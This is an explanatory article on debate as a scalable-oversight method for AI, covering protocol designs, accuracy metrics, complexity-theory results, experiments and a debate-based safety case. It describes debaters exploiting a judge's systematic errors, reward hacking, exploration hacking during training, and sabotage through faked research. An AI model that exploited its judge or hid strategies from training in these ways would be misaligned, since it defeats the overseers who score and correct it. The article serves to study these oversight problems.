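# Debate between AI models before a judge: does argument make verdicts more accurate or only more persuasive?

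## How a debate before a judge works and how its verdicts are measured

Debate is a method for supervising AI in which two models argue over a question and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves. Researchers have since tried it with language models and with student debaters, on material from science fiction stories to competition mathematics. In some experiments, judges who heard the arguments decided correctly more often than judges who heard nothing, but in others they did no better or slightly worse.

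Debate is meant to address a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train a language model largely by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more common, which works as long as the scorer can tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues point out that people can demonstrate some tasks themselves and can recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Length causes the same problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person can grade quickly.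 A scorer who misses the flaws rewards answers that merely sound right, and the model learns to produce more of them. In a debate, a second, equally able model tries to find the flaw and show it to the judge.

### One debate, from question to reward

Suppose the tenant of a shop wants to leave after three years. The lease is eighty pages long, and two copies of the same model have read it, but the judge has not. When asked whether the tenant may leave on the third anniversary, model A answers yes and model B answers no.

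In the first round A quotes clause 14, which lets the tenant leave on that date with six months' notice. B quotes clause 31, which cancels the right if any rent arrived more than thirty days late, and points to a payment in the second year that was forty days late. The judge, who had leaned towards yes, now leans towards no. In the second round A quotes a later amendment in which the landlord waives "all consequences" of past late payments. B replies that the amendment concerns only the interest on late rent. The judge reads the two lines, finds no mention of interest, and decides for A. She has settled a question about an eighty-page lease by reading a few sentences, and the 2018 proposal is based on the hope that debate can narrow other questions in this way.

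The last step is to reward the debaters. Irving and colleagues define debate as a zero-sum game, so whatever one side gains the other loses. During training, a developer might give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, then adjust both models to make winning moves more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the blog post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores.) They collect eight verdicts from a judge model and reward each debater with its share of the votes, so if six of the eight favour the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The procedure is attractive, but also worrying, because nobody needs to know the correct answer to run it.

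### Choices in the design

The lease debate is between two rival answers. Many recent experiments instead use a proposer, which writes a solution such as a computer program, and a critic, which assesses it. This setup suits tasks that do not come with two ready-made options. Experiments differ in how hostile the critic must be. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct. Kenton and Janzer's team tried two prompts, instructing the critic in one to confirm correct solutions and in the other to present the strongest evidence against any solution it was shown.

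When a question has two fixed answers, experimenters usually assign one to each debater, so one has to defend a false answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also examined "open debate" between large language models (LLMs) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given on its own and the other takes the opposite side. This is closer to real training, where nobody knows in advance which answer is correct.

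Debaters can take turns or write simultaneously. When they take turns, the second speaker rebuts the first and may also get the last word. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write simultaneously because earlier work had found that judges leaned towards the second speaker. However, the 2024 Google DeepMind experiments found no significant difference between the two styles. The order in which debaters appear in the transcript can matter too. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) showed each transcript to their model judges twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time.

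A more consequential choice is what advantage the debaters have over the judge. In the lease case it is an information gap, because they have read the document and she has not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of gap with questions about short stories that the judges could not open. Debaters could quote from the stories, and the software marked genuine quotations so that judges could trust them. If the judge had the lease too, but the debaters were better at reading leases, the gap would be one of capability. The 2024 Google DeepMind study added many tasks with a capability gap, in mathematics, logic and science. A debate can help with an information gap just by giving the judge missing facts, so success there does not guarantee success when everyone sees the same material.

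Judges can be people or models. Debate was meant to help human supervisors, but human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected 507 decisions from human judges and more than 75,000 from models. Model judges also matter in their own right, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models to score the training of the next generation, with people writing the rules and auditing the results.

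AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure that has no judge and no winner. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the same procedure formally, with a majority vote after the last round. Experiments on this procedure can show whether models improve their own answers through discussion, but not whether a weaker supervisor can pick the right side of an argument between stronger models.

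### What to compare a debate with

A judge who is right 75% of the time after a debate might have done as well without it. The simplest check is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the possible answers and chooses one without hearing any argument. When the judge can't see the text that settles the question, direct answering is close to guessing.

Michael and colleagues introduced another comparison, consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and no opponent replies. In the lease case, the judge might hear only B, who would have no reason to mention the amendment. Experimenters usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which an expert model may mislead a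 person who cannot check its claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to everyday use, in which a person decides whether to accept a single model's answer. Researchers disagree about whether requiring the consultant to defend wrong answers makes consultancy too easy to beat, and some prefer "open" consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct.

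The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when answering directly. Accuracy after debate was therefore 10 percentage points higher than after consultancy and 28 points higher than when judges answered directly.

In a third design, Carro and colleagues had each judge choose an answer and give a confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. This shows who changed their minds and in which direction. Comparing two separate groups of judges would not show this.

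### A verdict as an answer and as a reward

Sometimes the verdict is the product. The tenant gives notice or stays, and what matters is whether the judge got this case right.

When debate is used for training, the goal is a better model, and the verdict only serves to score it. Irving and colleagues observed that once training is over, the procedure can stop as soon as the models have stated their answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further, keeping only the proposer's first response and allowing the critic to lie if the pressure makes those first responses more correct. A training study therefore also has to measure the proposer's accuracy. For the research group Arcadia Alignment, the final test is whether a proposer that wins more debates also solves more problems. Mistakes also matter differently in the two uses. Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge who approves a wrong answer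 teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge who rejects a right one only withholds a reward.

### Accuracy, win rate, confidence and defensibility

Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) notes that the earlier debate experiments relied on debate's effect on accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual solution, which is to test whether the procedure raises non-experts to the level of experts. Accuracy can overstate how well a judge detects errors. If 80 of 100 proposed solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions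 and average the two results.

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. It measures persuasion, and computing it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. When two copies of one model debate and swap sides on every question, each should win about half the time, whether verdict accuracy is 0%, 100% or anything in between. A debater can also raise its win rate by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right.

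Confidence is how sure the judge claims to be, and calibration is the match between that claim and the record. A perfectly calibrated judge is right on 70% of the verdicts she gives with 70% confidence. Michael and colleagues rewarded their judges for honest reporting with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to prolong the debate. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a probability of 0.9 scores −0.15, an even split scores −1, and a probability of 0.1 scores −3.32. Confident mistakes cost so much that a judge does best on average by stating what she really believes. Calibration matters in training too, if the judge's probabilities serve as the reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, an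 OpenAI model, gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly, so the researchers retrained it on human judgments before using it as a judge.

Defensibility is how well someone can justify a verdict to others from the record, whether or not the verdict is right. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), on AI that moderates online content, uses a strict definition in which a decision is defensible if a valid chain of reasoning leads to it from the stated rules, the precedents and the content under review, with no outside premises. Suppose A had overlooked the amendment to the lease. The judge would have decided for B, citing clause 31 and a late payment that nobody disputed. A reviewer with only the transcript would have agreed, but the verdict would have been wrong. A lucky guess, by contrast, is correct but hard to justify. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making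 Environments* (2026), a paper on management, recommends assessing the quality of outcomes and of justifications separately before studying how they relate. *Why do humans reason* offers a psychological reason to expect the two to differ. It argues that human reasoning is a device for finding arguments and therefore favours decisions that are "easy to justify but not necessarily better".

### A hundred questions

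A hypothetical judge answers 100 questions, hears a debate on each, and answers again. She gets 60 right at first. After the debates, she corrects 20 errors but also abandons 20 right answers, so she still has 60 right, although her average confidence has risen from 65% to 85%. In a second case, she again corrects 20 errors but abandons only 5 right answers, so she finishes with 75 right.

| | Before debate | After, first case | After, second case |
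|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Errors corrected | – | 20 | 20 |
| Right answers overturned | – | 20 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 5 | 25 | 10 |

In the first case, the judge changed her mind 40 times, and half of those changes were for the worse. She could now defend all 100 verdicts with quotations from the transcripts, but 40 would still be wrong, and her overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 25. In the second case, 20 of her 25 changes were improvements. She is still overconfident, but the argument has made her verdicts more accurate.

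In the first case, the debates corrected half of the judge's wrong answers (20 of 40) and overturned only a third of her right ones (20 of 60). Her accuracy did not change because she started with more right answers than wrong ones. When a judge is usually right at the start, debates must correct wrong answers at a much higher rate than they overturn right ones just to keep accuracy the same. Carro and colleagues kept the two kinds of change comparable by arranging for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

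Averages can also hide poor calibration. For example, a judge might be right every time she is 50% confident but only half the time she is 100% confident. If she gives equal numbers of both kinds of verdict, her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, even though she is badly calibrated at each level. Michael and colleagues therefore grouped verdicts into ten-point confidence bands and compared confidence with accuracy within each band.

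The dispute over debate is about whether hearing two models argue makes a judge's verdicts more accurate than the same judge's verdicts under direct answering or consultancy, or mostly makes the judge more confident and the verdicts easier to defend without increasing the number of right answers. It is also about the conditions under which each happens. Another question is whether several judges who hear the same debate are right more often when they vote separately or when they discuss it first.

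## The case that argument favours the truth

People who expect debate to improve verdicts argue that a liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything an opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The central claim of Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Much of the theory since then has tried to find settings where it can be proved.

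In the paper's version of the game, each debater chooses its own answer and may give the same one as its opponent, so neither is required to deceive. The paper also discusses rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but this makes the game worse. Nobody can give the judge a definition of honesty in advance, so two debaters who gain by agreeing could agree on the same lie.

If the central claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for three further results, which they argue for but do not prove. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there. The trained models would be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures, so developers would lose little by using debate.

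### How a long argument shrinks to one point

A full answer to most questions is a tree of points, objections and replies, too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through that tree. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had then switched to Hawaii instead of answering, she would have lost, because abandoning a line of argument counts as conceding it. This rule stops debaters from escaping refutation by changing the subject.

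Counting prime numbers shows how debate can narrow a disagreement. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then says which half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
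| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge notices that it is 3 × 5 and decides for Bob. The judge has checked four additions and one number. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but a wrong total means that the count for at least one half is wrong, so Bob always has a wrong count to challenge. If Alice had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully. A range of about a million numbers would take only 20 halvings.

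Bob's part is harder than it looks because he has to know which half is false, and the 2018 argument assumes he always does. If he couldn't count primes and picked halves at random, he would have a one in two chance of choosing correctly at each of the four steps, and so a one in 16 chance of reaching a lie hidden in a single number. With a million numbers, his chance would be about one in a million.

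### What a limited judge can decide

To prove a theorem about the tree, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can settle only fairly easy questions. With a hint from one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, like a completed sudoku. Computer scientists call this larger class NP.

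Now let a second adviser attack the hint. The judge can then settle whether Alice has a proposal that survives every objection Bob could raise, and each further exchange adds a layer. Let q be the question and H the judge's final check. Alice wins when

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes,

where Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on, and Bob chooses the rest. The statement is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. A textbook result in complexity theory says that one can rewrite any problem in the class PSPACE in this form, with a number of moves that grows only polynomially. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps. The debaters simply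 play out the game and the judge checks where it ended, much as a novice who can count the score knows which of two Go champions has won.

The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power, because optimal play requires finding the best move among exponentially many on every turn. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in applying H, and that someone has already put the question into a form that H can settle. The authors call the result an analogy and don't expect trainable models to cover all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that a weak judge need not limit the difficulty of the questions. In principle, the limits would come from the models and from developers' ability to train them.

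### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate, so the authors tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen lit pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, up to four or six in total. They chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them. A search program with full access to the judge picked each move after simulating 10,000 continuations.

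In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and keep to it. The program tried all nine false digits for each image and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked. In a version that was harder for the honest side, the liar won whenever the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
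|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The percentages are the judge's accuracy. Commitment made a large difference, which fits the theory, because a liar who can adapt the story has many more ways to avoid being refuted. The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. The authors suspect this is because debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not show a dark spot where the stroke of an 8 should have been.

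The experiment is a good demonstration that an honest selection of evidence can beat a dishonest one when neither side can forge anything. It shows less about whether the opponent was necessary, because it compared debate with random pixels and did not test a single honest adviser choosing pixels for the judge.

They also built a website where people could argue about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. In their example, Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying, answers that the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. The authors played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew the game, but they reported no formal results.

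### Honest debaters with ordinary computing power

Real models can't search exponentially many moves. A liar may be able to quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take the opponent impossibly long to find, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that this can't happen for a certain class of problems. On these problems, an honest debater can win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the reasoning is.

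Their simplest protocol uses cross-examination. Model A writes out its whole chain of reasoning, model B names one step as mistaken, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters and the judge may also question copies of either model that haven't seen the exchange. A lying model then has to invent a story that its copies will also tell, without being able to coordinate with them.

Because people disagree, the paper also describes a version that treats human judgement as probabilistic. Its example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes one study as methodologically flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would see the flaw. If B disputes this, the question goes to raters. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise B wins.

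A long review contains many such steps, and tiny misestimates in all of them could add up to a false conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if each rater probability changes by at most a small amount δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × δ, for a known number K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so debate saves labour only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For a review with 10,000 steps, K would have to be well below 100.

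A fixed number of samples can still be large. With the constants printed in the protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times. A version of the theorem was also checked with proof software, using different constants, which the paper advises readers to trust. The result describes how the judge's work grows and shouldn't be used to estimate what an experiment would require.

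The assumptions about people matter more. Debaters must be able to predict very accurately how a person would judge any step. A person with enough time must also be able, in principle, to check the whole chain of reasoning. Raters may make random errors, but their average answer counts as correct by definition. The paper leaves open whether debate can work when human judgement is simply wrong on some questions.

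### Whether the judge needs a second debater

Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s and 1990s how a weak checker can sometimes verify the work of a single untrusted prover, but their most powerful general results require a task with an exact mathematical definition. The theory treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that one can ask it questions but can't inspect how it arrives at answers. The classical theorems fail once a computation depends on such a box, and adding a competing prover is one way to recover their power.

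Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this remedy assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They construct single-prover protocols for robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The judge can then check a sample of the answers instead of all of them. They obtain a similar result for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure. They consider robustness a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn is of little use.

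Chen and colleagues' paper supports the general idea more than its title suggests, since they agree that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model by looking at a small part of its work. But their result means that successfully checking an argument doesn't necessarily show that debate helped, because a well-designed interrogation of one model might have been enough.

### How little the judge has to read

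The cost of human judges depends partly on how much of a transcript they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide correctly.

Take a computation made of a million logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes about 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million. She then reads the output Alice claimed for that gate and its two inputs, three more bits, and checks whether they fit. In general the judge needs at most

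log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits. The authors prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are, apart from a technicality about advice fixed in advance, the PSPACE problems of the 2018 theorem. They also prove that nobody can do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least about log₂ n of them.

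According to the paper, a judge would in practice need to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, however difficult the problem. That estimate is a little optimistic, because the paper's formula gives about 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates. But 43 bits is still a tiny amount to read for a computation that no person could follow.

The theorem achieves this by leaving all the work to the debaters, who have unlimited computing power and may produce an enormous transcript. The judge applies a fixed rule and never errs. Because the judge reads so few bits, misreading one could reverse the verdict, and the theorem doesn't allow for such errors. The authors' list of open questions includes debaters with limited computing power and judgements about human values.

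### Arguments that don't hang on a single detail

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know where the lie is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that removes this requirement for arguments of a certain kind. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob may object that her conclusion depends too heavily on every smaller claim being right, and if he is correct, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

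Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, because 16 bad ones would still leave her a majority of 50. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, roughly one in four, of finding a bad one. But if Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one is enough to lose her the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

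Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each small claim gets a weight, such that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the claims. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob's chance of choosing a false claim is always at least 1/ρ.

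The chances multiply over several levels. If every claim splits into 99 others over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one on each run. Three hundred runs would expose a false conclusion more than 99% of the time, and an honest Alice would win every run.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, prover-estimator debate, offered a guarantee only on average and a weaker kind of equilibrium. Li and colleagues also prove that if the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers. Better rules therefore can't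 avoid the need for many human answers when everything in an argument depends on every detail.

The condition resembles the robustness that Chen and colleagues ask for, which Li and colleagues describe as a special case of their own condition when only a single step is considered. Two lines of work that disagree about whether an opponent is needed therefore give much the same account of which arguments a weak judge can check. Both also leave the judge exposed to her own mistakes. In the October protocol, the correct answer to a claim at the bottom of the tree is defined as whatever human judgement returns, so the theorem protects the judge from a dishonest debater but not from her own false beliefs about those claims.

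### Learning what the judge will accept

All of these results are about games in which winning strategies exist, but training still has to find those strategies. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that theorists have neglected this problem and should put learning at the centre. They doubt that advanced AI will differ from people mainly by solving extremely hard computational problems. They think it more likely that it will have learned facts about the world that people haven't.

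In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. They know a set of standards of proof the judge might use, but not which one applies. After each debate they hear the verdict but never the true answer. In a small example, there is one question with two possible answers, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One argument leads to the correct verdict whatever the critic replies, while the other makes the verdict depend entirely on the critic. If the proposer chooses at random, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument a quarter of the time. If the critic then fails to object, the proposer wins, so it has no reason to change and gives the same wrong answer forever.

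The usual objective doesn't rule out the critic's failure to object, even though it looks like a blunder. In the worst case, the proposer has an unbeatable argument in every round and the critic loses them all whatever it does, so by that measure every strategy is equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. In the example, this reduces the expected number of wrong answers from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

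In another case they construct, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even with the better objective, while two cooperating debaters, who choose their arguments jointly to learn the judge's standard, make at most one mistake. This counts against the claim that competition is what brings out the truth, though only in a constructed case. Cooperation here also means that both debaters are already trying to find the right answer, whereas debate is supposed to work for developers who can't assume that.

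The other finding concerns unreliable judges. In standard models of learning from one example at a time, if the feedback is wrong in k rounds, a good learner makes about k mistakes plus terms that become unimportant over time. In debate, on some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes at least a constant times d × k mistakes when the judge is wrong in k rounds. A judge who errs on 2% of debates could therefore leave the model with an error rate much higher than 2%. The earlier theorems mostly assume that the judge's standard is known and correct, and this one gives a reason to think that small departures from that assumption can lead to many more mistakes.

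### What economists found about advocates

Economists studied a similar problem in courts and regulation long before anyone proposed debate for AI. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The information in their model is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

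Under that assumption, a sophisticated decision-maker may need to hear from only one party. A buyer who knows that every seller has an inspection report will assume the worst of any seller who won't show it. Any seller whose report is better than the worst then gains by showing it, so only the worst reports stay hidden. This requires the buyer to know what evidence exists and what the seller wants. If she doesn't, or if she takes silence at face value, even competition between parties is not generally enough to inform her. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as they are by design in a zero-sum debate. Each side then has reason to reveal the facts that the other would hide. In the lease dispute, this is why model A, the tenant's advocate, produces the amendment that B has reason to withhold.

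Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. He found the first procedure strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof. An arbitrator who hears the parties can decide in advance which of them must produce evidence, and can hold that party's silence against it. An arbitrator who investigates alone learns less from finding nothing, because nobody was trying to hide evidence from her or show it to her. In Shin's model, too, parties can withhold evidence but not invent it.

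Evidence also takes work to find, and *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to reward that work. Suppose an organisation can pay its investigators only according to the decision it makes. A single investigator who finds strong evidence for one side has little reason to look into the other, since evidence for both would cancel out and leave the decision where it began. Two advocates, each rewarded when their own side prevails, will both keep looking. The main model assumes that any evidence found is genuine, although the paper also considers agents who conceal what they find. Debate training rewards models in a similar way, according to the verdict and not the usefulness of what they contributed. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, allowed payments to depend on the information provided and found that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

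The economic case weakens when producing evidence is costly and each side shows only its best. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared an adversarial court, which sees the most favourable item from each side, with an idealised neutral investigator, who averages a sample. Neither was better in every case. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, also let the parties misrepresent evidence at a cost.

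Some debate experiments almost perfectly satisfy the assumption that evidence can be verified. The judge in the digit experiment saw real pixels, and the judges in the short-story debates saw quotations that software had checked. But when a debater says that a step in a long proof is "standard", or that an experiment would probably fail, the debater might be mistaken or lying, and the transcript has no mark showing whether the claim is true.

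### From accurate verdicts to honest models

A judge who always decided correctly would not be enough to make a trained model honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one is for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It focuses on the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, and its argument needs all of the following.

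1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play. A model might avoid trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The authors don't yet know how to rule this out.
2. At that level of play, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known fraction of cases. For this, a debate along one path must give the same result as a judge's review of the entire tree of arguments, so obfuscated arguments must not win. The entire tree must itself lead to the truth, the people who judge its end points must not make systematic errors, and small changes in their judgements must not change the answer.
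3. The error rate stays low once the company puts the system to work. The authors propose to keep debating its real outputs and retraining it on the results.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 1% of them are bad, about ten are bad, so successful sabotage has to require many more than ten.

The last condition confines the argument to low-stakes settings, where a few bad actions could not do great harm. The authors would therefore reset the data centre regularly and accept a research paper from it only if the paper survived several separate debates. They say that current techniques don't support a strong version of the argument.

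*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this kind of work from the standpoint of industries with a longer history of safety cases. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. According to the paper, alignment work tends to produce a justification after development, just before the system goes into use.

Experiments on verdict accuracy mainly provide evidence about the judges' part in the second condition. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts to achieve. Random mistakes should average out over training, but consistent ones make judge hacking possible. Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence from trial debates, starting in areas such as mathematics where experimenters can compare verdicts with known answers. A judge who does well in those areas may still do badly on questions whose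 answers nobody can check.

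## The case that argument favours persuasion

Sceptics argue that a debater is rewarded whenever the judge rules in its favour, even if the ruling is wrong, so a model can learn to cause any mistake that the judge makes consistently.

Suppose a question has a true answer whose proof is hard to follow and a false answer that sounds like common sense. When one debater defends the true answer and the other defends the false one, the judge picks the false answer 60% of the time, even after hearing the best rebuttal. The debaters choose their own answers, and if both choose the same one, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning.

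| | Opponent gives the true answer | Opponent gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| First debater gives the true answer | 50% | 40% |
| First debater gives the false answer | 60% | 50% |

Whatever the opponent does, a debater wins 10 percentage points more often with the false answer than with the true one. Both debaters therefore learn to give the false answer, and the judge no longer has a true answer to choose. If she had preferred the truth 60% of the time, both would have learned to give the true answer. Training can thus make a model always give an answer that the judge only slightly prefers.

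When choosing a judge for training, the share of questions on which she leans the wrong way therefore matters more than her average accuracy. Suppose Ruth has a 60% chance of being right on any question, while Sam is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. In an experiment where one debater has to defend each answer, Sam's verdicts are more accurate. But debaters that fully learned each judge's habits would tell Ruth the truth on every question and Sam the truth on only 70% of them.

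Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They hope debate can prevent it, because the opponent gains by pointing out the exploit. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, argues that an AI trained only to argue against proposals could learn to talk a person out of almost anything. Debate helps if "defeaters have defeaters", meaning that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, and so does every bad reply to that explanation.

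Even if such an explanation always exists, it may be too long for the debate, the honest debater may be unable to find it, or the judge may not believe it.

### When the honest side runs out of time

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debates that are too short. The world in their model is a list of features, and each argument reveals the value of one feature. Each side gets N arguments. Misreporting a feature doesn't pay, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, although she ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to show her. At the end, debater A's score is

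|judge's belief − B's answer| − |judge's belief − A's answer|,

so the answer closer to her final belief wins. This is a generous model, with an unbiased judge and no successful lies.

If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them and the debate reaches the truth. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

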